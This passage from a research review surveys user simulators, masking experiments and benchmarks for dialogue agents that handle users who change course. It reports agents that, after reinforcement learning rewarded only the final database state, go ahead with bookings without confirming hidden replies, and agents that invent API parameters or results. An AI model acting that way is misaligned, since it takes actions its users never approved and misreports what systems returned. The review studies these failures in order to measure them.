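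Both steps could cause trouble when a user changes course. If the retriever looks for similar conversations, it will match an unfinished restaurant booking mostly with other restaurant bookings, which nearly always continue. A filter could also discard a short remark that cancels the booking, such as "not at this time". Qian does not report either problem, but the design makes both possible. His main measure, joint goal accuracy, is the standard all-or-nothing score for state tracking, averaged over all turns. With abandoned transactions at 0.5% of turns, as in MultiWOZ, a tracker could miss them all and lose only half a percentage point.

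## Would simulating the missing behaviour work better?

A developer who knows which user behaviours the simulator lacks can add them to it instead of labelling real dialogues. Campagna and colleagues decided against this, partly because they expected that simulating rare patterns would distort the training data. Other groups have tried it, including an Amazon team that used it in a commercial product.

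### A user who wants two tickets instead of three

Developers using Alexa Conversations, Amazon's tool for building voice applications, supply a few annotated "seed" dialogues, and the tool generates the rest of the training data. According to *Alexa Conversations* (Acharya, Adhikari and colleagues, 2021), it usually generates about 10,000 dialogues from about 10 seeds. A pizza-ordering application needed seven seeds, while a rule-based system for the same job would have to cover hundreds of paths.

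The simulator described in *Dialog Simulation with Realistic Variations for Training Goal-Oriented Conversational Systems* extends Machines Talking to Machines, in which a user bot and a system bot converse to produce dialogue outlines. The simulated user starts with a goal, which is a sequence of linked requests plus the values the user will supply. For example, the user might search for films in Sunnyvale after 2pm, choose the 4pm showing of *Tenet* from the results, and book two tickets for that showing.

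The simulator has two ways to choose a goal:

- The Golden Goal Sampler extracts the goals in the seed dialogues and draws from them at random, with fresh values each time. This keeps the training data close to what the developer wrote.
- The Markov Goal Sampler builds new goals one request at a time. It estimates from the seeds how often each kind of request follows another, so that

$$P(\text{goal}) = \prod_i P(\text{request}_i \mid \text{request}_{i-1})$$

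Suppose one seed dialogue goes from a film search to a question about the cast, and another goes from a question about the cast to a booking. The Markov sampler can then produce a user who does all three in a row, although no seed dialogue contains that sequence. The simulator allows only valid goals, in which every request has the details it needs.

The user may change her mind at random about something she said earlier in the conversation. The simulator samples an alternative goal with the same requests but different values. If the system hasn't yet made the affected API call, it just updates the value. Otherwise, it repeats the call and reports the new result.

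The simulated user can change her mind only in narrow ways. She can ask for two tickets instead of three, but she can't lose interest in the cinema, because the alternative goal always contains the same requests. She may abandon a request that the system can't fulfil, but that is different from dropping one that was going well. She also works through her requests one after another, so she doesn't switch domains halfway through one. Of the classes that Campagna and colleagues found missing, Amazon's simulated users come closest to eager parameters, because they sometimes give more details than the system asked for.

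To test the simulator, Acharya and colleagues built a ticket-booking application from 35 seed dialogues and collected 50 Wizard-of-Oz dialogues, which professional annotators labelled. They compared the simulator with a baseline that varied the wording and values of the seed dialogues but kept their structure. With the simulated flows, the system was 18.5% better at recognising names and values, 20.9% better at choosing the next action, and 52.8% better at choosing an action with all its arguments.

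These gains are relative, so they are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A 52.8% rise could mean going from 40% to 61% or from 60% to 92%. The improved score can't exceed 100%, so the baseline scored at most about 65% on the last measure and was probably quite a weak system.

The gains also combine the effects of new goals, changes of mind, and unprompted suggestions from the simulated system. Some of the gains may come from ordinary conversations that weren't among the seeds. The test set averages 5.74 turns per dialogue, or about 287 turns in total, which at MultiWOZ's rate would include only one or two abandoned transactions.

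### Altering the user's words

*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) simulated a different kind of gap between training data and real users. Its toolkit, LAUG, alters existing user sentences by changing individual words, paraphrasing whole sentences, turning text into speech and back to introduce recognition errors, and adding hesitations and corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge".

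Five language-understanding models had F1 scores between 91% and 93% on the original MultiWOZ test set. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The scores fell by 6 to 11 points on altered sentences, and training on such sentences recovered roughly 60% to 80% of that loss.

Real speech was much harder. On 240 utterances spoken by real people, the same training raised one model's score only from 63.6% to 66.8%, and another's from 65.2% to 69.1%. These gains of three to four points are close to the smallest gains on the altered test sentences, so the benefit carried over. But the models lost over 20 points more on real speech than they usually did on LAUG's own alterations, and the training recovered less than a sixth of the loss on real speech.

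Models like these are now old, and some of the remaining loss may come from speech-recognition errors that no language-understanding model could correct. The result is also weak evidence about off-script behaviour, because LAUG mostly changes how users express a request and doesn't change the order of their requests.

### Removing part of the user's reply

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied users whose replies reach the agent with pieces missing. They split each reply from a simulated customer into sentences and gave each sentence a probability of 0.2 or 0.4 of being replaced with the word "inaudible". If a customer asks to return a water bottle, gives her order number, and requests a refund to the original card, the agent may receive everything except the order number. The opening message always arrives intact, and the simulated customer isn't told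 that anything has been lost.

Bao and colleagues call the simulated customer "strong" when her replies arrive complete and "weak" when some sentences are masked. They chose masking because it changes only how much of each reply arrives. Prompting a language model to be vague may also change what the customer knows or wants, and using a smaller model has similar side effects.

They trained two small agents, Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The tasks came from the retail part of *τ²-Bench* and from ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks in MultiWOZ's domains. Each trained agent then faced all three levels of masking. The success rates for the 4-billion-parameter agent were:

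| Training customer | τ², no masking | τ², 0.2 | τ², 0.4 | ToolWOZ, no masking | ToolWOZ, 0.2 | ToolWOZ, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 40.5% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Strong | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 80.5% | 74.6% |
| Weak, 0.2 | 45.1% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| Weak, 0.4 | 47.1% | 42.2% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 80.5% | 74.8% |

Masking hurt every agent, and training with masked customers didn't fix the problem. On *τ²-Bench*, the two agents trained with weak customers did slightly worse at the heaviest masking than the agent trained without masking, and they scored 7 to 9 points lower with strong customers. On ToolWOZ, the differences were small and went in both directions.

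Mixing the levels of masking during training, or increasing the masking gradually, didn't help reliably either. These schedules recovered 7% to 29% of what the 4-billion-parameter agent lost to the heaviest masking, and all of these gains could have been due to chance.

The experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. On ToolWOZ, three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points, so a real gain of three points would be easy to miss. The 2-billion-parameter agent trained at the heaviest masking beat its strong-trained counterpart by 5.6 points with weak customers on *τ²-Bench*, but that difference was also within noise. On ToolWOZ, it scored 1.6 points lower than its counterpart.

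The evidence of harm is clearer for the larger agent on *τ²-Bench*. Bao and colleagues compared weak and strong training at several points during the runs and at all three test levels. Weak training scored lower in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average. But these comparisons reuse the same few training runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments.

### Why more questions didn't help

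An agent that misses a sentence can ask the customer to repeat it. Bao and colleagues told the agent in its prompt that replies might be incomplete and that it should ask before calling an API. On ToolWOZ, the agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply. Its success rate at the heaviest masking rose by 1.9 points without training and fell by 1.2 points after strong-user training, both within noise.

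They then looked at what would have helped. They took 150 partial conversations in which masking seemed to have removed something important, copied each one, and continued the copies in different ways:

| Change to the conversation | Gain over leaving the reply masked |
|---|---|
| Restore the full reply | 11.0 points |
| Ask the customer to repeat herself once, at that point | 4.5 points |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 points |
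| Ask whenever anything is masked | 1.3 points |

A well-timed question recovered about 41% of the loss, but this figure is probably too high. An audit found that 39 of the 150 conversations hadn't lost any required booking detail and that six others had partly wrong labels. In the remaining 105, one question recovered only 25% of the loss.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to identify which part of the task is still open. When they asked the 4-billion-parameter agents to list missing details, the agents flagged 62% to 65% of the details labelled as missing, but also 53% to 58% of those they had already received. The much larger gpt-oss-120b, which played the customer in these experiments, flagged 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those already received, so this part of the problem may be specific to small models. However, telling the agent directly which details were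 missing gained only 1.5 points, so that information isn't sufficient on its own.

On *τ²-Bench*, the trained agent was already fairly good at recovering names, addresses and order numbers. When masking hid one of these, it asked for the missing detail 76% of the time, and it recovered the detail in 94% of those cases. The few details it never recovered account for only about one point of the strong-trained agent's 12.7-point loss.

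Strong-user training also made the agent more likely to proceed without confirmation. When masking hid the customer's "yes" to a request for confirmation, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After strong-user training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checks only the final database, and the customer had nearly always agreed in training, so going ahead without asking again rarely lowered the reward. This matters for abandoned transactions because the agent would also go ahead if the hidden reply had been "never mind".

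### Giving credit to individual turns

Bao and colleagues' remedy changes how the agent learns from its conversations. They start from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method in which the agent attempts the same task several times, here eight. Each attempt's score, called its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. GRPO then uses this score to encourage or discourage every turn of the attempt equally. If the agent asks a good question early on and later ruins the booking, training discourages the question as well.

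STAGPO, or state-grouped policy optimization, adds a score for individual turns. Before acting, the agent writes a short note, hidden from the customer, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and what the agent has tried. Software reduces the note to a key, which on ToolWOZ consists of the domain, the pending action, which details are known and the outcome of the last API call. The key leaves out the values of those details, so two attempts in which the agent knows the day can share a key even if the days differ.

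Turns with the same key, from at least three of the eight attempts, form a group that the method can compare. Leaving out a few technical details, the advantage of turn *t* in attempt *i* becomes

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{0.95^{\,T_i - t}R_i - \bar{G}}{\sigma}$$

The first term is GRPO's score for the whole attempt, where *R* is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the average and spread of rewards in its group. In the second term, *T* is the attempt's last turn, and the power of 0.95 reduces the reward for a success the longer it takes. *Ḡ* is the average of these discounted rewards across the matching turns.

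Suppose three attempts reach the same point in a restaurant booking, where the agent knows the area, type of food and party size, but not the day. Two ask for the day and succeed, one after three more turns and the other after five. The third tries to book without it and fails. If half of the eight attempts succeed, GRPO scores every turn +1 in a successful attempt and −1 in a failed one. The discounted rewards at this point are 0.86, 0.77 and 0, and their average is 0.54. STAGPO therefore changes the scores for these three turns to about +1.63, +1.46 and −2.09, which discourages the premature booking more strongly than GRPO does.

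This can work even if the notes are inaccurate, as long as attempts in similar situations produce the same key. Rewarding accurate notes failed in earlier experiments because a note's accuracy was almost unrelated to success. Writing notes alone didn't help either.

Before reinforcement learning, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on 33 of its own successful training dialogues. This "cold start" takes far fewer resources than annotating Campagna and colleagues' 168 dialogues, since it needs no human labels or stronger model. It also serves a different purpose. It apparently makes the notes more consistent across attempts, so more turns have a match, but it shows the agent nothing about how real customers behave.

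On ToolWOZ at the heaviest masking, the success rates were as follows:

| Method | 2B, strong training | 2B, weak training | 4B, strong training | 4B, weak training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.7% | 72.0% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| GRPO with the cold start | about 67% | 62.5% | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| STAGPO with the cold start | 72.9% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 81.5% |

With weak training, STAGPO beat plain GRPO by 4.8 points for the smaller agent and 6.7 for the larger. It also did well when masking was lighter or absent.

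But the table supports training with weak users less strongly than these gains suggest. With STAGPO, replacing strong users with weak ones in training added 3.9 points for the smaller agent and only 0.7 for the larger. When the larger agent was trained with strong users, GRPO did almost as well as STAGPO once it had the same cold start.

The result depends on combining STAGPO with the cold start. Without it, STAGPO reached 67.1% with the smaller agent and weak training, below plain GRPO's 72.0%. The GRPO figure is sensitive to the setup, since the same kind of training produced 62.1% in the earlier cross-evaluation, under different settings. The results for the larger agent come from single runs.

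On *τ²-Bench*, STAGPO beat plain GRPO by 16.6 points for the smaller agent at the heaviest masking, but GRPO with the cold start came within one point of STAGPO. STAGPO also used a modified reward on this benchmark, which gave partial credit for correct actions and penalised failed API calls.

All the customers in these experiments were simulated, and they were cooperative apart from the masking. The word "inaudible" marked exactly where something was missing, whereas a real customer who forgets to give the date leaves no such mark. A developer also has to design the key by hand for each domain.

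### Thirteen ways to be difficult

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) changes what the simulated user does. Its simulator is a 9-billion-parameter language model trained on human conversations and then on 13 kinds of difficult behaviour.

The behaviours come from ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they sent each message to an AI assistant and how they felt about its replies. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to mark and group uncooperative behaviour. "Abrupt intent switching", where a user changes goals before resolving the current one, closely resembles a domain switch. "Unresolved thread abandonment" resembles an abandoned transaction, and "request overloading" overlaps with multidomain turns.

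The most common behaviour, at about 41% of instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. A study of public transcripts alone could easily miss this, because often only the user's private explanation reveals it. But these conversations were with general assistants, so customers making bookings may behave differently.

To practise the behaviours, the simulator played customers in support scenarios with written records and company policies. A language model scored how clearly it showed the assigned behaviour (*e*), whether it did so at a suitable moment (*p*), how natural it sounded (*n*), and whether it kept to the facts of the scenario (*c*). The reward was

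$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

and was halved if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of acting it out. This was a real problem at first. In 41% of its early conversations, the simulator said something like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". A third of the practice scenarios assigned no difficult behaviour, and after training, the simulator remained cooperative in nearly all scenarios of this kind.

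Phan and colleagues then trained one Qwen3-8B agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight environments, including travel planning, puzzles, persuasion and customer service, with users played by nine language models that had not been used as users in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. It averaged 29.54, against 26.10 for the other agent.

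Another method raised the average to 31.09. It uses the simulator's private thoughts and next message to write a coaching note on each of the agent's replies. Training then gives more weight to the words in the reply that the note makes more likely. The agent doesn't see the notes when it talks to users.

The consistency across nine users makes it unlikely that the agent had only learned to exploit one simulator. It is weaker evidence that another training run would give the same result, because all nine comparisons use the same trained agents. All nine users were also language models.

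The average includes tasks very unlike a booking. With Ditto-8B, a simulator used as one of the test users, the agents all scored 14.55 in the customer-service environment, and coaching lowered the score to 12.73. The gains with that user came from other environments, such as persuasion and function calls.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the 13 behaviours contributed, because MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways. When Phan and colleagues removed the behaviour training, the simulator's agreement with human users on one measure fell from 80.2 to 73.9. This shows that the training made the simulator more realistic, but they would have to train an agent with each version of the simulator to find out whether it also made the agent better.

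### Lost information and changed behaviour

Both studies can be right. Masking removes information the agent needs, and the best response is usually to ask for it again. The agents in Bao and colleagues' experiments already did this for most lost identifiers, so they had little to learn from more practice. Masking also makes success depend partly on which sentences happen to disappear. A sensible attempt can therefore fail by chance, which makes the training signal noisier.

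When a customer drops a booking to ask about hotels, her message contains the information the agent needs, but the right response differs from the one the agent learned from ordinary conversations. The agent therefore has something new to learn, and the reward can distinguish an agent that follows the change from one that carries on with the booking. The contrast isn't perfect, because some of the 13 behaviours, such as refusing to answer a question, do involve missing information.

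There are also more mundane explanations. Bao and colleagues kept the same simulator and changed only what reached the agent, while Phan and colleagues replaced the whole simulator. GPT-5.5 may have been a poor training partner. On *τ-bench*, a fixed agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users but more than 82% when GPT-5.5 or another frontier model played the customer, so an agent trained with such a model probably practises too easy a version of the job. The agents and tasks also differed. Adding one behaviour at a time to an otherwise unchanged simulator would distinguish between these explanations.

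### Does simulating rare behaviour distort training?

Bao and colleagues' results lend some support to Campagna and colleagues' warning. On *τ²-Bench*, frequent masking lowered the larger agent's success with strong customers by 7 to 9 points and brought no measurable benefit. The drop was only about 3 points when a third of the agent's training conversations had no masking, which suggests that the rate matters. On ToolWOZ, the same agent lost almost nothing, so the damage isn't inevitable.

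The MIMESIS results suggest that training with difficult simulated users does not badly distort an agent's expectations. Phan and colleagues describe ordinary language models as too cooperative and explicit to be realistic users, yet the agent trained with their more difficult simulator also did better when five frontier models of that kind played the user. Badly distorted expectations should have made it do worse with these easy users. Amazon's simulator also used changes of mind that developers hadn't put in the seed dialogues, and its models still improved on human conversations, though from a weak baseline.

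The type of system probably also matters. Campagna and colleagues' parser must choose one reading of each sentence, so unrealistic rates of user behaviours in its training data can make it drop bookings that users still want. An agent that isn't sure can ask, "Do you still want the restaurant?" An extra question does much less harm than a lost reservation, so the agent can work with a rougher estimate of how common each behaviour is. This works only if training rewards such questions, and strong-user training on *τ²-Bench* did the opposite.

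The warning therefore seems too strong as a general objection to simulating rare behaviour, but it is still a good reason to choose the rates carefully. To test whether simulation is the better use of a budget, a developer could train one system with a simulator set to the rates in a small labelled sample, train another by spending the same amount on labelling more real dialogues, and compare the two on each kind of off-script turn.

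## Do current language models cope when users change course?

Current language models usually detect when a user changes course, but they still complete fewer tasks than when the user states everything at once. They had much more pre-training than Campagna and colleagues' parser and were not trained only on one task simulator, so user behaviours missing from a simulator can't fully explain their remaining failures.

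The tests below all use scripted changes of course. They measure how sensitive a model is to a change but not how often users make one, so their results don't estimate how often a deployed agent would fail.

### Moving to another task

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations backwards from problems with a known answer. The original problem, such as a grade-school maths question, becomes the user's final request, and a language model invents earlier requests and details that could have led to it. The user can reveal a detail late, revise an earlier one, or switch functions, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The original answer key still works because the conversation always ends at the original problem.

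In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, which gives up to seven user turns:

| Task | Problems | GPT-5.5, one message | GPT-5.5, with changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one message | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 200 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 100 | 80.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Web search | 100 | 65.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
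| Software repair | 50 | 86.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

The maths result is the clearest, since all nine models lost 16 to 22 points on problems they could nearly always solve from one message. On software repair, GPT-5.5 lost only three tasks and Gemini one. Three other models fell to zero, but Tack and colleagues link such collapses to agents reaching their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the models understood the user.

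Tack and colleagues call the function switch the hardest kind of change, which holds for maths but not for web search. In maths, GPT-5.5 scored 96% with late details, 97% with revisions and 87.5% with switches. In web search, it scored 62% with switches but 46% with late details.

GPT-5.1 was also asked after each turn of the maths conversations what the user currently wanted. When a conversation had two changes of the same kind, it was right 98% of the time for late details, 96% for revisions and 82% for switches. After a switch, the user states only what is new, so the model has to work out which earlier details still apply. Some of these conversations may be ambiguous to people too.

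*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested goal changes in a setting closer to customer service. Its 315 tasks cover banking (50), airlines (100) and retail (165), and many adapt tasks from *τ²-Bench*. Each simulated customer has an ordered list of goals, such as proving her identity, reviewing her transactions and disputing a charge. She moves to the next goal after four turns on the same one, after a helpful answer, or when the agent asks if she needs anything else. She often announces the change.

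GPT-4o recovered from 79% of the goal changes in banking and 88–92% in the airline and retail sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 59% in banking and 79–92% elsewhere, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate ranged from 32% to 68%. Rana and colleagues give Gemini a rate of 48.6% on the new airline tasks in their abstract, but explain in the appendix that they lacked the credits to measure it.

These rates are weak evidence that the agents coped. An agent "recovers" if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it never achieves the goal. Rana and colleagues tested three models that are now old, and they give no results for the same tasks without a goal change, so it isn't clear how much the changes lowered performance.

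### Replacing or withdrawing a requirement

A user can also keep the same task but change what she wants from it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built the IntentFlux benchmark from tasks in programming, maths, databases, summarising and tool use. The user may replace one value with another mid-conversation, or state a constraint and later withdraw it. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, so a model that still followed it would be penalised.

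Eight models attempted 125 tasks in four versions. Averaged over the models, the share of fully correct answers was:

| Version | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Final request in one message | 60.2% |
| Conversation with few changes | 36.3% |
| Moderate number of changes | 29.5% |
| Many changes | 21.6% |

When users made many changes, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 59.2% to 18.4% and GPT-5.4's from 60.8% to 22.4%. On a larger set of tasks built in the same way, the hardest conversations contained on average only 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn constraints over about 37 turns.

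To check whether length was the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the whole request in the first turn, then added neutral confirmations until the conversation was as long as the one with changes. The model scored 0.734 out of 1, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the conversation with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss. But the user in the conversation with changes also adds requirements bit by bit, so the rest of the loss could come from the changes of mind, the gradual delivery, or both.

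### A request that arrives in pieces

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) separates these two effects with a benchmark called Intent-Eval. In one of its 414 tasks, the user asks how much a chef spent on four bags of onions. She gives the number of bags, the weight of each bag and the price per pound in separate messages. In some versions, she also suggests that the chef bought two bags instead, then either accepts or rejects the change. The correct answer is $150 if she accepts it and $300 if she rejects it. In a neutral version, she asks two questions about the number of bags without proposing a change.

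The table gives the average accuracy of eight models. The tool-call column, calculated from the published scores for each model, covers the 104 tasks in which the model has to call functions with the right arguments:

| Conversation | All tasks | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Task spread over several turns | 55.4% | 45.6% |
| Spread out, with neutral questions | 51.0% | 41.5% |
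| Spread out, with an accepted change | 49.9% | 41.8% |
| Spread out, with a rejected change | 47.4% | 40.9% |

Spreading the task over several turns lowered scores by 36.3 points, far more than any change of mind did. A rejected change lowered them by another 8.1 points, but neutral questions alone lowered them by 4.4, so about half of that additional loss might come from any extra discussion of the requirement. These results suggest that spreading out the task also caused much of the loss in IntentFlux.

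Tool calls are the closest of these tasks to making a booking, and scores on them were only 0.6 points lower after a rejected change than after neutral questions. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better after a rejected change (53.8%) than without one (51.0%). In IntentFlux, Gemini 3.5 Flash's tool-call score also rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705, as the number of changes increased, while its scores in programming and maths fell sharply.

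The large drop for tool calls spread over several turns may be partly due to the scoring, which is based only on the final response. Some tasks require several calls, such as one to calculate the area of each of three gardens. A model that made two of these calls in earlier turns and only the third at the end could fail, although a real customer might be satisfied.

Outside tool calls, rejected values sometimes enter the answer. In one maths problem, a worker earns $0.80 per task. The user proposes $0.90, then says the revision doesn't work for her, but GPT-5.6-Luna still used $0.90. Across ten models, the rejected content appeared in about 60% of the responses that became wrong only when the user proposed and rejected a change. That share may overstate how often models used the rejected content, since the check also counts values mentioned only in the explanation.

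Even when the user stated the whole task, proposed a change and rejected it within a single message, accuracy was 7.5 points lower than with the plain task. The drop was larger in conversations with four rejected changes, where accuracy was 20.8 points below the version without interruptions. The same number of neutral exchanges lowered accuracy by 8.1 points.

### The old value stays in the conversation

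In older systems, a state tracker overwrote a value when the user changed it. A language model has no such record unless a developer adds one, and it reads the whole conversation each time it acts. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) examines what happens inside eight models when a user changes a value, using MultiWOZ and SGD, another dataset of task-oriented dialogues.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal activations. After a user changed a value, a classifier could identify the old value from the activations at the point where she first mentioned it, with 87% to 90% accuracy. Accuracy for the new value was 89% to 94%, and guessing would give 50%. It is partly inevitable that the old value remains readable, because later words can't alter a model's representation of earlier ones.

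Dokme and Heck then blocked the models' access to a value's original mention and measured how much their preference for that value fell. On a logarithmic scale, it fell by 14.7 units if the value was still current and by 6.3 if the user had replaced it. Outdated values therefore still influenced the models, though less than current ones did.

However, old values probably cause only a minority of failures in ordinary bookings. When Dokme and Heck sorted 687 requirements that Qwen-7B had left out of its database queries, only 38 were consistent with confusion between competing values. In 230 cases the model's activations didn't clearly show that the requirement was active, and in 197 the model seemed to have the right information but didn't use it. Dokme and Heck couldn't clearly classify the other 222.

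### Tangents, impatience and half-finished messages

Customers can also be difficult without changing what they want. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested four such behaviours on 89 MultiWOZ tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks:

- The user asks for an unavailable service, such as a window seat when the booking API has no option for seats.
- The user goes off on a tangent, and complains if the agent ignores it.
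- The user becomes impatient after a failure or a delay, and stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.
- The user sends incomplete messages, such as "Book train, 2" or a sentence that breaks off halfway.

They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-70B. The losses below, in percentage points, are relative to a cooperative user, and the averages come from the published scores for each model:

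| Behaviour | MultiWOZ, five-model average | τ-bench, five-model average | GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable services | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Tangents | 14.4 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Impatience | 5.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Incomplete messages | 11.5 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

Tangents hurt performance the most on average, partly because each agent had only 30 steps to finish. Replying to small talk or complaints uses up steps, as does apologizing to impatient users. Performance might drop less for a deployed agent without such a tight limit, though its customers would still have to wait.

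Incomplete messages did much more harm on MultiWOZ than on τ-bench. On MultiWOZ, agents had to look up how each API works and sometimes invented parameters instead. This error almost never occurred on τ-bench, where the prompt already contains the full documentation. When users requested unavailable services, the larger Qwen model made up API results more often, which resembles the "pretending" that Kim and colleagues saw in GALAXY.

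GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five, lost relatively little from any single behaviour. But when a user combined two of them, its success on MultiWOZ fell from 92.7% to between 76% and 86%, depending on the pair. The two weakest results came from combining incomplete messages with either tangents or unavailable services.

### Which of the older gaps do these tests cover?

The scripted changes match only two of the five off-script classes that Campagna and colleagues named, and neither match is close:

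| Older class | Closest scripted change | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Domain switch | Function switch in Tack and colleagues' test, or goal change in Rana and colleagues' | The user has fully specified the first task before she switches, or she often announces the change |
| Abandoned transaction | Withdrawn constraint in Zhang and colleagues' test | The user drops one requirement but still wants the task done |
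| Multidomain turn | None | Tack and colleagues allow only one function per turn |
| Eager parameters | None | Late details are closer to the opposite |
| Unknown agent state | None | The agent under test chooses its own moves, so it can't depart from a simulated agent's script |

A rejected change resembles an abandoned transaction even less than a withdrawn constraint does, because the user never adopts the change. Unavailable services correspond to the unsupported requests in Kim and colleagues' study. Tangents take the user outside every domain, so they aren't domain switches.

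The scoring of these tests makes it hard to include a transaction that the user abandons entirely. Three of the benchmarks compare a final answer with a known solution, so the user has to want something at the end. Shim and colleagues reran any conversation in which the user hadn't communicated her whole goal. None of the results therefore shows whether a current agent would stop when a customer says "Nevermind" halfway through a booking and leaves. Zhang and colleagues do report that models often correctly left a withdrawn goal out of their final answers. This is encouraging, but an omission from an answer is easier to check than the halting of a transaction already under way.

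*AgentChangeBench* offers one anecdote about multidomain turns. A simulated customer was supposed to ask her bank to unlock her card and then dispute a charge, but she asked for both in her first message. GPT-4o verified her identity, listed both actions, asked her to confirm them and attempted both, though the dispute returned an error. Both requests concerned the same bank, so this was easier than handling a restaurant booking and a hotel search in one sentence. Still, GPT-4o recognised both requests without developer-supplied examples of such turns, whereas the few-shot parser got most multidomain turns wrong.

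### Reminders and further training

If models lose track of what the user wants, a summary of the current request should help. Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary at every turn, and its accuracy on database queries with two function switches rose from 65% to 75%. The model scored 80% when the whole request came in one message, so the summary recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

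A deployed agent has to write its own summary. In Zhang and colleagues' StateForge, a second language model maintains a list of the requirements that still apply. When the user replaces or withdraws one, this model deletes it along with any conclusions that depended on it. The main model receives the list just before the user's latest message. The list is an explicit dialogue state like the one older systems kept.

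StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score on IntentFlux from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single message. The benefit may not depend on the structured list, because in a separate run a plain recap with a similar computing budget scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within chance.

Users can supply the recap as well. Zhang and colleagues also tested the Qwen model on 100 tasks with live tools, covering deliveries, in-store services and travel. When the simulated user changed her mind, the model's partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594, although it fully completed 19% of the tasks either way. When she restated her final request at the end, the score was 0.720. An agent that reads a booking back before making it might get some of the same benefit, because the customer can correct any errors.

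Training can improve the model itself. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model being trained sees the full conversation, while a frozen copy sees only a clean, one-message version of what the user finally wants. Training then moves the first model's word probabilities towards those of the copy. The method used between 201 and 455 tasks for each model and subject, with simulated conversations and no hand-labelled dialogues. Averaged over four fairly small models, accuracy changed as follows:

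| Conversation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task spread over several turns | 46.1% | 59.4% |
| With neutral questions | 42.7% | 55.6% |
| With an accepted change | 41.0% | 50.9% |
| With a rejected change | 31.5% | 38.6% |

Accuracy rose in every kind of conversation, by 10.8 points on average. However, the models improved more on conversations without a rejected change, so the accuracy gap between those and conversations with one grew from 14.6 to 20.8 points. The training apparently helped the models assemble a request from pieces more than it helped them ignore a rejected proposal.

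Shim and colleagues' training experiment is closer to the original problem of a simulator that leaves things out. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on successful MultiWOZ conversations, first with only cooperative simulated users and then with all four difficult behaviours added in equal amounts:

| Test user | Trained with cooperative users only | Difficult users added |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
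| Unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Tangents | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatience | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

A pre-trained model can still fail on user behaviour that its training simulator left out. After training with only cooperative users, the model did well with them but scored 30 points lower when users asked for something unavailable. Adding this behaviour to the training conversations closed most of the gap without making the model worse with cooperative users. But the same simulator produced both the training and the test conversations, so some of the improvement may be specific to how it simulates difficult users.

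## Does success with simulated users carry over to people?

Success with simulated users carries over only partly. Agents usually complete fewer tasks with people than with simulated users, so benchmark scores tend to be too high. Training with simulated users can still produce an assistant that people prefer, but the best evidence comes from open-ended chat and from a simulator trained on real users' messages.

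### The same tasks with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and simulated customers on all 165 *τ-bench* tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. For the human conversations, 451 people recruited in the United States read task descriptions and played the customers described. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer on the same tasks.

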